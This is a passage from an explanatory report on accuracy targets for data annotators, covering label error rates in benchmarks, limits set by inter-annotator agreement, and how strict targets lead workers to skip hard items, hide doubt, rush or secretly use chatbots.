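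A common minimum was 5,000 approved tasks. In online forums, people said that reaching it had taken them between a month and a year, with a median of 2.25 months. Kummerfeld describes this as full-time effort in the abstract, but assumes 20 hours a week in the paper's calculation, for a total of almost 200 hours. Most of that work is poorly paid, and experienced users advised newcomers to focus on getting approvals before worrying about money.

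Approval rates also recover slowly after rejections. An annotator who has completed 1,000 tasks and had 20 rejected by clients has a 98% approval rate. To reach 99%, she needs to complete another 1,000 tasks without a rejection, which would take about 39 hours at the 140 seconds per task implied by Kummerfeld's estimate. She would have to do the same work even if all 20 rejections came from one client with a faulty answer key.

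Thresholds do predict quality, however. Kummerfeld gave two tasks to annotators in 15 bands of experience and approval rate, with about 15 people in each band. One task was to find every mention of two people or things in a text. Fewer than a quarter of annotators with approval rates below 99% reached an acceptable score. In a follow-up with 92 people who had rates of at least 99% and at least 1,000 approvals, 65% did. Annotators below 99% also did consistently poorly on the second task, which was to rate how positive or negative a text was.

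The number of approvals mattered less consistently. More experienced groups did better on the first task if they also had high approval rates, but many people opened that task and gave up, so the results partly reflect who chose to finish. On the second task, quality did not rise steadily with experience. Kummerfeld concluded that clients could often accept workers with far fewer than 5,000 approvals, and recommended running a short paid trial and inviting the people who did well. A trial tests the skill the client needs and spares newcomers months of unrelated work. Kummerfeld also warned that clients might respond to the findings by demanding higher approval rates, which would leave annotators more exposed to unfair rejections.

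### Why companies keep strict gates

Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said the platform refuses to explain suspensions in detail because the explanations would help scammers. The argument has some force, because dishonest users who were told which answers led to their suspension could learn which questions were tests and tell others. Pawloski replied that honest people should not be punished for what scammers do, and that they deserve to know why they have lost their livelihood.

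The two positions are partly compatible. A platform could keep its active test questions secret but tell suspended workers whether the reason was accuracy, speed or suspected fraud. It could also show them the disputed answers after retiring the questions. Neither disclosure would help a scammer much on the next test.

The clients Wang and colleagues interviewed cared most about quality and cost, and most knew little about who their annotators were or what training they had. One client's team hid test questions among the ordinary tasks to measure average performance and find people who were struggling. Without such tests, a client who never meets the annotators would find it hard to tell careful work from guesses. Annotation companies compete on quality. The Argentine firm in Miceli and Posada's study promoted its performance metrics to clients, and Mercor publicly claims to accept only 1%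 to 2% of applicants, according to bianet.

Misunderstood instructions may cause more bad labels than carelessness does. A manager at a Bulgarian annotation company told Miceli and Posada that problems came less from laziness than from misunderstood requirements and differing interpretations. One US fact checker guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. The fact checker had an interest in blaming the instructions, but the manager had no obvious reason to excuse the workers. If they are right, removing workers who fall short will exclude some careless people but leave most of the errors, because the replacements will read the same instructions.

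An appeal lets an annotator show that the instructions or the gold label were at fault. Fairwork, a project that rates platforms on their treatment of workers, says that clients should not be able to withhold payment for completed work, and that platforms need a clear and reasonable process for rejecting it. In its first ratings of online platforms, published in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Work in the Planetary Labour Market* (2021), 9 of 17 had a formal process for appealing decisions such as rejections and suspensions. Appeals cost money because someone qualified has to read them, but they can also improve the test. In the example above, whenever the flawless annotator disagrees with a gold label, the label is wrong and the platform needs to correct it.

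## How accurate can careful people be?

Annotators can be right more than 99% of the time on clear items with few categories. On harder work, even specialists fall well short of that, and people asked the same question two weeks apart often change their answer. A 97% target can therefore be lenient, demanding or impossible, depending on the task.

### Labels for pictures and short texts

The best-known estimates of labelling error come from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for mistakes in ten widely used test sets, the collections of labelled items that researchers use to compare models. Software flagged labels that looked wrong, and five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each flagged item, except in two very large sets, where they judged a random sample of the flagged items. The workers could pick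 the existing label, the software's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five picked the existing label, the label counted as an error.

By this measure, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. Error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of 50 million sketches. The workers confirmed only about half of the flagged labels as errors.

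Some of these errors were not clear mistakes. In ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the workers rejected 2,916 labels. For 597 of these, most workers thought the existing label and the suggested one both fitted the picture, and for another 598 they reached no majority. The last column of this table counts only the labels for which workers agreed on a better one, which in ImageNet was 1,428, or about half.

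| Test set | Labels counted as errors | Labels with an agreed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 categories) | 0.54% | 0.18% |
| IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) | 2.90% | 0.69% |
| ImageNet (photographs, many categories) | 5.83% | 2.86% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 categories) | 5.85% | 3.18% |

The number of categories seems to matter a good deal. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both consist of small photographs, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many categories and about eleven times the error rate.

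These figures only approximate human error rates. They probably understate the errors in the datasets, because nobody checked the labels that the software did not flag. They also describe finished datasets, some of which relied on automated collection, and Northcutt and colleagues found more errors in those datasets than in the carefully curated ones. A few of the corrected labels were also wrong, even though all five Mechanical Turk workers had agreed on them. Still, the results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggest that a 99% target is reasonable for clear pictures and a short list of categories.

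### How agreement limits accuracy

For most specialised tasks there is no answer key, so researchers report how often annotators agree. Agreement doesn't tell them how accurate the annotators are, but it does limit how accurate they can be. If two people give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. So if they agree on a share *a* of the items, their average accuracy cannot be higher than

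(1 + a) / 2

Two people who agree on 80% of items can average at most 90% accuracy. To average 95%, they have to agree on at least 90% of items, and to average 99%, at least 98%. Low agreement can therefore rule out a high accuracy target, even though high agreement proves little about accuracy.

*Building a comprehensive syntactic and semantic corpus of Chinese clinical texts* (2016) reports how closely trained annotators agreed when they split clinical texts into words, labelled the grammar, marked medical entities and recorded how those entities were related. The study measured agreement with the F1 score, which is twice the number of marks that two annotators have in common, divided by the combined total of their marks. The limit above also applies to F1 if the two make about the same number of marks.

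| Task | Agreement (F1) | Highest possible average score |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting text into words | 0.983 | 99% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.956 | 98% |
| Marking medical entities | 0.922 | 96% |
| Full grammatical analysis | 0.865 | 93% |
| Recording relations one by one | 0.755 | 88% |

Careful people could meet a 95% target on the first three tasks but not on the other two. They could meet a 99% target only when splitting text into words, and then just barely.

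With practice, agreement on medical entities rose from 0.848 to 0.927 over the last three rounds of training, and it was still 0.922 when the real work began. Agreement on relations rose from 0.742 to 0.805 in the same rounds but fell to 0.755 in the real work. A manager who based a target for relations on the final training round would have set it too high.

### Questions written by experts

Writing a hard question with a correct answer is more difficult than choosing a label, and recent audits of expert-made tests have found high error rates. FrontierMath is a set of problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the test, released a new version on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing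 12. The error rate was no higher in the hardest tier, where 19 of the 50 problems (38%) were changed.

A month earlier, Epoch AI had said in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog for the new version does not list how serious each error was, so the 42% may include some less serious errors.

Even careful authors can produce a rate like this, because small chances of error add up over the steps of a long solution, just as they do over the objects in a road image. Anyone who sets an accuracy target for expert-written work therefore has to say whether it applies to each step or to the whole answer.

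Reviewers miss flaws as well. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and automatic tests decide whether each fix works. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 existing problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of those 500 problems, in which at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that used another name would fail.

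The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI picked because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and a model is more likely to fail a flawed problem. If the other 362 were all sound, about 16% of the full set would be flawed, or roughly one in six, even though three experts had reviewed each problem. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the selection would tend to miss problems whose tests are too easy to pass.

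OpenAI then recommended a different test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. Software flagged 286 tasks as suspect, and two separate reviews then checked those tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken. Even the error rate therefore depends on who is judging. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same deep review.

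Models can still pass some of the "broken" tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes.

### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

*Humanity’s Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 2,500 questions collected from subject experts. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) summarises an independent audit of the test's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, used one of them and outside experts to compare the official answers with published research. They found that the research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's organisers later ran their own check and found an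 error rate of 18%.

Scale AI, which helped create the exam, says human experts reviewed 13,000 questions and cut them to 3,000 for the first public release. But according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

The way the organisers chose questions may have mattered more than the question writers' skill. They wanted questions that the leading models of the time would fail. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and give wrong official answers to 5% of them. If a model solves 90% of the 950 sound questions, only 95 of those are kept. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones are kept too, because even a correct reply won't match the official answer. About 34% of the 145 questions in the final set then have wrong answers, although the experts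 were right 95% of the time.

These rates are not a good guide to training data in general, because these tests are unusually hard and most training data does not have to defeat the best models. Some of it does, though. The specialists whom Dagens PS described are paid to write problems that make a model fail, so the same filter operates on their work. A platform that pays only for problems the model gets wrong will pay for a lot of wrong official answers unless someone checks them independently. If it then scores the writers on accuracy, they will look much less competent than they are.

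### Choosing the better of two answers

Accuracy is hardest to define for preference comparisons, which supply much of the data behind chatbots. In 2022, OpenAI reported that the annotators who compared answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even though it had chosen them with a screening test. Anthropic reported the same year that its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who compared its model's answers only about 63% of the time. If Anthropic had used its researchers' choices as gold labels, the crowdworkers would have scored about 63%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

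Recent agreement figures can look much better, but the kappa of 0.890 for NVIDIA's dataset describes only the data left after filtering. Kappa can't be calculated for many datasets because, as Xu, T.y.s.s and Plank point out in *Position*, preference datasets routinely merge several people's judgements into one label.

An agreement rate of 73% could come about in very different ways. If every pair has a clearly better answer and each annotator independently picks the wrong one 16% of the time, two annotators will agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. More care or better training could raise that figure. But if nobody makes mistakes, only 46% of the pairs have a clear winner, and people split evenly on the rest, two annotators will still agree on 46% + 27% = 73% of pairs, however careful they are.

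A manager who sees only the 73% cannot tell these cases apart. Harvey and colleagues also note that agreement is not necessarily meaningful for preferences. If two answers are equally good, neither choice is an error, and an annotator's "accuracy" is just how often she shares the reviewer's taste.

Either way, annotators can't come close to a 95% target on comparisons like these. They would have to agree with one another at least 90% of the time to average 95% accuracy against any fixed set of answers. A project could reach the target by keeping only the pairs with an obvious winner, but it would lose the close comparisons, which may be more useful for training the reward model.

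### Asking the same person twice

Annotators' consistency with themselves limits their accuracy, as their agreement with each other does. An annotator who changes her answer to a question with one right answer was wrong at least once. Researchers rarely check for this. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found 56 papers that did, out of more than 80,000, and more than half of the 56 are about machine translation. When a paper made clear how much time passed before a question was repeated, the repeat usually came in the same session, when people may have remembered their first answer. Two of the papers compared different intervals, and both found that people became less consistent as the interval grew.

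In their own test, Abercrombie and colleagues had sixteen crowdworkers label 50 short texts for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The workers gave the same answer 74.2% of the time. They were most consistent (80.5%) when deciding whether a word or phrase referred to something, and least consistent (69.2%) when judging whether a text was positive, negative or objective.

All the workers had a 100% approval rate on the platform, so they had passed the strictest entry requirement a client could set. A few careless people do not seem to explain the result either, because everyone scored between 67.5% and 81.5%. The authors accept that inattention may have played some part, and the sample was small.

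By the formula above, people who are 74.2% consistent can be at most about 87% accurate. This limit applies only to difficult items, because the researchers deliberately chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. But a few such items are enough to make a strict target impossible to meet. If a fifth of a project's items were this difficult and the annotators never made a mistake on the rest, their average accuracy could not exceed 97.4%, so the group could not meet a 98% target.

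Some of the platforms that Miceli and Posada studied treated a changed answer as spam. Platforms with that rule would flag these crowdworkers on about one in four of the repeated texts.

The same experiment casts some doubt on using repeated items to find out why people disagree. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected people to contradict both themselves and one another on ambiguous texts, but to disagree only with others on subjective texts. Two researchers sorted the texts into ambiguous, subjective and straightforward, but these categories did not explain the results. The two also had trouble agreeing on the sorting, with a kappa of 0.47 at best and only 0.02 for one of the tasks. A manager can therefore use repeated items to measure how stable the labels are, but may not be able to use them to decide whether to rewrite the instructions.

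### Two experts who repeated their own work

Experts can be extremely consistent when the material is repetitive. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) analyses the grammar of medieval Latin documents, which repeat the same formulas. When the same or nearly the same words recurred weeks or months later, its author gave them the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and attached them to the same word in the sentence every time. The study treats these figures as an upper bound because repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

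Results are very different when the task requires interpretation. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. The segments began in much the same places each time (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but the functions changed far more (kappa 0.17 to 0.29).

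The expert had designed the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain the changes. The changes weren't random either. In two of the myths, the expert often assigned much the same functions but started one of them a step earlier or later than before. This is only one person's work on an unusual task, and the labels might have been more stable if the scheme had defined the functions as well as naming them. Still, the result shows that a single expert can be reliable about one part of an annotation and unreliable about another, so a project that collects both needs a separate target for each.

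Shvets also had three AI models repeat the task, and their labels were more stable, with a kappa between 0.50 and 0.85. The models did their runs almost back to back, so a direct comparison is unfair. Even so, people who reward consistency might judge an annotator who secretly uses a chatbot to be more reliable than one who rereads the text and thinks again.

### Item order, tiredness and screen layout

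Some variation comes from the way a project presents the work. In one of the experiments Beck (2025) reports in *Improving Annotation Quality*, annotators labelled hate speech and offensive language, and their labels changed significantly depending on whether both questions appeared on one screen or on two. The labels also differed with the annotators' first language.

A follow-up study found that the more statements people had already labelled, the less likely they were to call the next one hateful or offensive. They may have grown tired, got used to the language, or adjusted their idea of what was normal for the dataset. The effect was small, so it would not by itself explain why somebody missed a 95% target. But it pushes everyone in the same direction, so a majority vote will not remove it if all the annotators see the items in the same order.

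These effects make it harder to tell who is at fault when a label is wrong. If an expert writes the gold labels on a two-screen form and the annotators use a one-screen form, the layout will cause some of the mismatches, but the annotators will be blamed for them.

In another of Beck's experiments, people checking labels that they believed an AI system had produced were less likely to correct a label if they had to supply the right value themselves. A firm that requires this of its reviewers may record a higher accuracy than its data actually have, because correcting a label takes more work than approving it.

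### Where 95% and 99% are attainable

A 99% target is reasonable for one person working on clear items with few categories, such as digits or simple photographs. Experts may also reach it on highly repetitive text. The target becomes doubtful when there are a hundred categories or when a picture can fit two of them.

A 95% target is realistic for a wider range of work, including marking medical terms and labelling parts of speech, if people are properly trained. It is too high for individuals labelling relations between medical terms, or working on any project where a large share of the items are difficult. A team can still deliver 95% if reviewers correct the work, as Baidu's did when its workers were right only about 90% of the time.

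The 98% that Indian firms reported for road images after three rounds of checks is therefore believable. The 97% that the GlobalLogic worker described for rating AI answers could be fair if most of the questions were factual, such as whether an answer gives the right date. But if the raters were mainly judging which answer was better, they would have to match the reviewer 97% of the time, even though OpenAI's screened annotators matched one another only 73% of the time.

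A client can find out which kind of task it has by asking two careful people to label the same 200 items separately before it sets a target. If they agree on 176 of them, or 88%, their average accuracy on those 200 items cannot be above 94%, and a 97% target would be higher than careful work can reach.

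## What do strict accuracy targets do to the way people label?

A strict target can make annotators more careful. It can also lead them to avoid hard items, guess what the reviewer will say, hide their doubts, rush, or hand the work to a chatbot. Researchers have seen some of these responses in Indian and Chinese annotation firms but did not measure how common they were. The Indian annotators also had to work fast, which could explain part of what the researchers saw. Experiments on crowdwork platforms show that some checks and bonuses improve the work.

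### How two Indian centres counted errors

*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two annotation centres in smaller Indian cities and towns. One of the researchers spent 160 hours there between June and August 2022, sitting beside annotators at work and talking to 30 of them, and to team leads and managers. In one project, nearly 100 annotators supported shops without checkouts. When a shop's AI system could not tell what a customer had taken, they watched the video and corrected the bill.

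If a quality checker changed an annotator's answer, the centre recorded the original answer as the annotator's error. It used these errors to calculate each person's accuracy rate. It then combined accuracy with productivity and a "goodwill" score, for things like compliance and unplanned leave, to rate everyone from 1 to 4.

This way of counting assumes that the checker is always right. Suppose an annotator and a checker each get 95% of yes-or-no items right and judge them independently. They will disagree on 9.5% of the items, and the annotator will be right in half of those cases. Her recorded accuracy will be 90.5% instead of 95%. A checker who sees her answers first will probably change fewer of them, but any wrong change still counts against her.

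Annotators also constantly turned their screens towards their neighbours to ask what they thought, although the records attributed each answer to one person. In one video, an adult entered a shop with three children, who ran between the aisles grabbing products, many of which the adult put back. Three or four annotators followed one child each, then decided together whether the bill was right. Their individual scores did not include this help, so an annotator who spent ten minutes on a colleague's problem fell behind on her own count.

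### "Precision labour" in China

*The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on nine months of fieldwork in China. An earlier conference paper, *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), describes the fieldwork in more detail. The first author spent nine weeks as an intern in an annotation centre and attended certificate courses, examinations and industry events. The 2024 paper's analysis uses 16 formal interviews and more than 150 pages of field notes and online archives.

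They use "precision labour" to mean the hidden and excessive work of turning ambiguous or uncertain material into labels that look clear and correct. They call the resulting accuracy "performative" because clients, managers and annotators produce it by deciding what counts as correct and then working until the figure meets the target, rather than simply measuring it from the labels. Clients usually wanted accuracy above 95%. Zimo, an annotator who had also worked as a reviewer, said accuracy meant meeting the client's requirements, whether the client asked for 98% or 99%.

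Each annotator's work went to a reviewer, then to a quality inspector, and finally to the client's staff, who sometimes also tested the data with algorithms. Work could come back at any stage. The firms enforced their standards with penalties, including pay deductions and unpaid retraining.

The 2025 paper is also the source Harvey and colleagues cite on managers who treat all low-agreement labels as errors. Those managers rejected large numbers of annotators, who then went unpaid. Rejecting annotators doesn't fix ambiguous instructions or items that lack necessary information. It also teaches those who remain that disagreeing with their colleagues is risky, even when they have noticed something the others missed.

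Zhang and colleagues conclude that the firms' punitive measures were often unnecessary, harmful and counterproductive for workers. Their fieldwork supports the claim of harm, since some workers described frustration and unstable incomes. It is weaker evidence that the labels got worse, because the ethnography had no comparison group doing the same work under a looser target.

### Skipping hard items

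The clearest example of a target changing someone's behaviour comes from a product-matching project in one of the Indian centres. An annotator called Teju had to decide whether two products were the same, but she could not tell whether the first was a film or a video game. She read the description closely and asked her colleagues, but none of them was sure. Another annotator, Ram, then advised her to skip it. If their accuracy dropped, he said, "they will call for a meeting and lecture us!" His advice made sense under the centre's rules.

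If skipped items don't count towards accuracy, labelling an item lowers an annotator's expected accuracy whenever her chance of getting it right is below her current accuracy. An annotator trying to stay at 97% therefore does better to skip an item even when she is 90% sure of the answer.

The effect grows quickly as the target rises. Suppose 10% of the items are hard, and an annotator gets 99% of the clear items right but only half of the hard ones. If she labels everything, her accuracy is 94.1%. The table shows how many of the hard items she has to skip to reach a higher accuracy.

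| Accuracy target | Share of hard items she has to skip |
|---|---|
| 95% | 20% |
| 97% | 62% |
| 98% | 81% |
| 99% | 100% |

Raising the target from 95% to 98% makes her skip about four times as many hard items, although she is no better at labelling. The client sees higher accuracy and may not notice that the data now contain very few hard items.

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues argue that developers can learn the most from such cases. This is true if the annotator can explain what makes the case difficult. A guess without an explanation about whether a product is a film or a game would have had little value, and Teju's decision to skip the item may have kept a wrong label out of the data. Skipping does the most damage when nobody reviews the skipped items, but it can be useful if they go to a specialist or to whoever writes the instructions.

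Shah and Zhou (2015), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment scheme to encourage workers to skip questions they are unsure about. In its simplest form, a worker's bonus doubles for every hidden test question she answers correctly, stays the same for every one she skips, and falls to zero if she gets any wrong. Answering pays off on average only if she is more than 50% sure, because she either doubles the bonus or loses it. A client who wants more certainty can offer a smaller multiplier. If a correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1.25, the worker should answer only when she is more than 80% sure.

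In preliminary experiments with more than 900 worker-task pairs, this scheme significantly reduced error rates without costing more. The scheme is very strict, since one mistake wipes out the bonus. But workers are told they may skip, and they risk only the bonus, whereas Teju had to worry about her performance rating.

### Guessing what the reviewer wants

An accuracy target rewards an annotator for matching the reviewer, even when her honest answer is different. Suppose she thinks a comment is probably hateful but expects the reviewer to call it acceptable. If she wants to protect her score, she will mark it acceptable.

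Clients often want annotators to predict a reviewer's answer. If the task is to apply a platform's rules on offensive speech, an annotator who predicts how an experienced reviewer would apply them is doing her job. Prediction is a problem when the client has hired her for her own judgement, or for knowledge of a language or culture that the reviewer doesn't share, because the client then gets her guess about the reviewer's view instead of what she thinks herself.

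In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation published between 2020 and 2025. They describe a pattern in poorer countries that they call "performative alignment", in which workers who fear they won't be paid suppress their own cultural understanding and guess what the client has in mind. They add that workers have a financial incentive to give quick, generic answers. They cite three papers for the pattern but don't estimate how common it is, so their review doesn't show that most annotators in these countries work this way.

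Zhang and colleagues found that annotators in China, trying to be as accurate as possible, let the output of AI systems influence their decisions and sometimes deferred to it as if it might be the correct answer. Munir and colleagues report a related problem in projects where people check labels that a model has suggested. The checkers are significantly more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the extra thinking needed to disagree. High agreement between people and the model in such a project may partly reflect people's reluctance to contradict it.

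Thinking about other people's answers can also make workers more accurate. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested social and financial incentives on online workers doing content analysis. The most effective incentives tied money to thinking about how others would respond, while the rest had little or no effect. One explanation is that imagining other people's answers makes workers reconsider their own. That helps if the question has a right answer, but it could hinder a project that is trying to collect a range of opinions.

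### Hiding doubt

Annotators may also hide their uncertainty because the system gives them no way to express it. In the Indian centres, a task had to be either right or wrong to be counted. Miceli and Posada describe platforms with narrow interfaces, fixed lists of labels and no way for workers to give feedback. On such platforms, an annotator who is 55% sure of a label submits the same response as one who is 99% sure.

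A strict target gives annotators more reason to hide doubt, because admitting it may invite a closer check. An annotator who flags ten doubtful items shows the reviewer where to look for errors, while a colleague who guesses on the same ten may have most of those labels accepted. The firm is penalising annotators for reporting where the data are weak unless it excludes flagged items from the accuracy score.

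Private consultation between annotators can also hide doubt. If three annotators discuss a blurry video and then submit the same answer, they appear to have reached it independently. Discussion may well lead them to a better answer, but if they agree on a wrong one, a majority vote can no longer correct it. Anyone who collects several labels for each item needs to know whether the annotators talked to one another first.

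### Rushing

Most annotators have to meet speed targets as well as accuracy targets. In one team, the lead announced each passing hour, reminded everyone that they had to finish at least 25 tasks, and said only those who had done so could leave for lunch.

The centres set these targets by timing a few annotators on new material and sending the result to the client for approval. Clients often asked for more. In a mapping project, the team concluded that 50 tasks an hour was realistic, but the client wanted 60 to 70, which would have cut the average time per task from 72 seconds to between 51 and 60. Another manager described clients who expected the pace to rise simply because the new tasks were slightly different from the old ones.

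Kantha, a senior manager, objected that the timing test measured only the first hour or so. People who have repeated the same task all day cannot keep up their starting pace. Managers also knew that rushing led to mistakes. Das, a junior team lead, said that when someone with a daily target of 250 products had matched only 30 or 40 in the morning, he expected more errors in the afternoon. He could also use low hourly counts to spot a broken tool or a confused annotator while there was still time to help.

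The managers who negotiated the hourly targets had a commercial reason not to push back too hard, because their firms were also trying to win more work from the same clients. Sometimes the firm raised the quality standard itself, so a strict target may start as the annotation firm's sales pitch. The client of the checkout project, for example, had not asked for quality checkers, but the centre checked every task at its own expense, reported 99.5% quality, and used the figure to propose that the client pay for dedicated checkers.

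All this makes it hard to say what accuracy targets do on their own. Someone with a 97% accuracy target and plenty of time has no reason to rush, whereas someone who has to finish 60 tasks an hour does, even if nobody measures her accuracy. Accuracy and speed targets can also reinforce each other. If a strict reviewer sends work back and the corrections don't count towards the quota, the annotator has less time for her other tasks.

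The pattern of confusion between labels helps to distinguish rushed or inattentive work from genuine disagreement. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examines labels for political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Setswana speakers often criticise indirectly, so annotators often disagreed about whether a text was negative or neutral (1,448 pairs of labels). This was the most common disagreement in every batch, but in batches five to seven agreement fell because annotators confused all the labels with one another more often. The study attributes part of this decline to "autopilot labelling", in which people stop paying close attention.

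A manager could use the same comparison. If annotators keep confusing the same two labels, the problem is probably the material or the instructions, but if every kind of confusion becomes more common over time, the way people are working has probably changed. The Setswana study does not connect the change to accuracy targets, and boredom could produce the same pattern in a project without targets.

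### Using a chatbot to do the task

The best-known estimates of how many annotators secretly use language models date from 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on the workers' keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text.

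Later that year, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky and colleagues found that the rate of language model use on a summarising task was about 30% when they gave workers no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to use one, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

Neither result shows that strict targets cause people to use chatbots. The workers were doing short jobs for researchers and had no 97% target, so convenience is enough to explain their chatbot use. Summarising is also one of the easiest tasks to hand to a chatbot, because a worker can paste in the text and copy out the answer. Rates of chatbot use were probably much lower at the time for jobs like drawing boxes around pedestrians.

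The 2023 figures are too old to show how common the practice is now, because chatbots have improved a great deal since then and their use has become harder to detect. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI system that answered online surveys and passed 99.8% of the attention checks meant to catch careless respondents. Two of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed in late 2025 raised crowdworkers' unwanted use of language models as a problem.

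Their interviewees also found that AI annotators tended to make fewer errors than people, though their errors were often harder to explain. Where that is true, a strict accuracy target rewards annotators who secretly use a chatbot and puts honest ones at a disadvantage. Adding more test questions with known answers will not help, because the chatbot will pass those too. A client that wants factual labels rather than human preferences might not mind the chatbot use, and could save money by using the model directly.

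### Checks that caught careless work

Low agreement sometimes means that people aren't doing the work. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinions on Reddit, eight Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each submission was for Brexit, against it or neither. The first two batches of 1,000 submissions had agreement scores of 0.746 and 0.710, below the expected 0.7975. The researchers then found that several of the most prolific workers had not been reading the texts. Some labelled at random, and others followed a fixed pattern to get through as many tasks as possible.

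These workers had passed the usual entry requirements of a 98% approval rate and 1,000 completed tasks. According to the study, they passed because many clients are afraid to reject bad work, since workers may retaliate with poor reviews. If so, the problem was earlier clients' leniency, which made the approval rate a poor guide to quality for later clients.

The researchers responded by comparing each worker's labels with the majority label of the other seven people. They flagged anyone who matched it less than 25% of the time, removed that person's labels from the affected batches and had the submissions labelled again. This threshold is very low, because someone who chooses at random among three possible answers will match the majority about a third of the time. A worker who guessed on many submissions would therefore usually pass. So would anyone who always answered "neither", since that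 was the right answer for most submissions. The check is unlikely to flag a careful person for an unusual opinion, but it will miss some of the people it was designed to catch.

Changing the task can work better than removing workers afterwards. In *Crowdsourcing User Studies with Mechanical Turk*, Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) asked workers to rate the quality of Wikipedia articles and suggest improvements. In the first round, 48.6% of the written responses were invalid. In the second, workers also had to answer checkable questions, such as how many images and references the article had. Invalid responses fell to 2.5%, and the correlation between workers' and experts' ratings rose from 0.50 to 0.66.

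The median time spent on the task also rose, from a minute and a half to just over four minutes. The new questions made people look at the article, so giving an honest rating took little more effort than making one up. The two rounds used different workers, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a fall from nearly half to one in forty is too large to dismiss, and it happened without anyone having to meet an accuracy target.

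### Do bonuses and stricter thresholds help?

Mason and Watts (2009) found in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* that paying online workers more led them to complete more tasks but did not make them more accurate.

Paying for quality can help, depending on the task. For *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues ran randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk in which workers earned a bonus if their work was good enough. The bonus improved the work on some tasks, including proofreading, but not on others. They concluded that a bonus works only if people can do better by trying harder. A proofreader can find more mistakes by reading a page twice, but Teju could not have worked out whether her product was a film or a game by rereading a description that left it out.

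Ho and colleagues also varied how good the work had to be to earn the bonus. On the tasks where bonuses helped, the exact threshold made little difference, though the bonus had to be large enough for people to notice. So a client who wants more careful proofreading may get it without setting the threshold as high as possible.

This is the closest of these experiments to a test of strict targets, but participants risked only a small bonus. Annotators who could lose all their pay or their job have a stronger reason to avoid hard items. They also work for months, which gives them time to learn what reviewers like, whereas an online experiment may be over in minutes.

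Munir and colleagues report that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialised subjects, and suggest that this is because volunteers are not rushing through tasks under the threat of non-payment. But volunteers tend to choose subjects they know. One of the studies in the review found that people with direct experience of a subject were much more accurate than paid crowdworkers, and knowledge could explain that result without any difference in incentives.

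An annotation firm could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people on the same project to accuracy targets of 90%, 95% and 99%, with the same instructions, pay and time. Researchers would then need to judge a sample of the items independently, including skipped ones, because the targets might distort the firm's own accuracy scores. If strict targets mainly make people more careful, the 99% group should be the most accurate on the whole sample. If they mainly encourage people to protect their scores, that group will have the highest recorded accuracy and the most skipped items, but its labels will be no better than the other groups' labels.

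## What do wrong labels do to a model?

A model can learn well from data with many wrong labels if the mistakes are random, because the right answer is still the most common one. Mistakes that recur on similar items can do more damage at a much lower rate, because the model learns them as part of the task. Both kinds of mistake count equally against an accuracy target.

### How random mistakes weaken the signal

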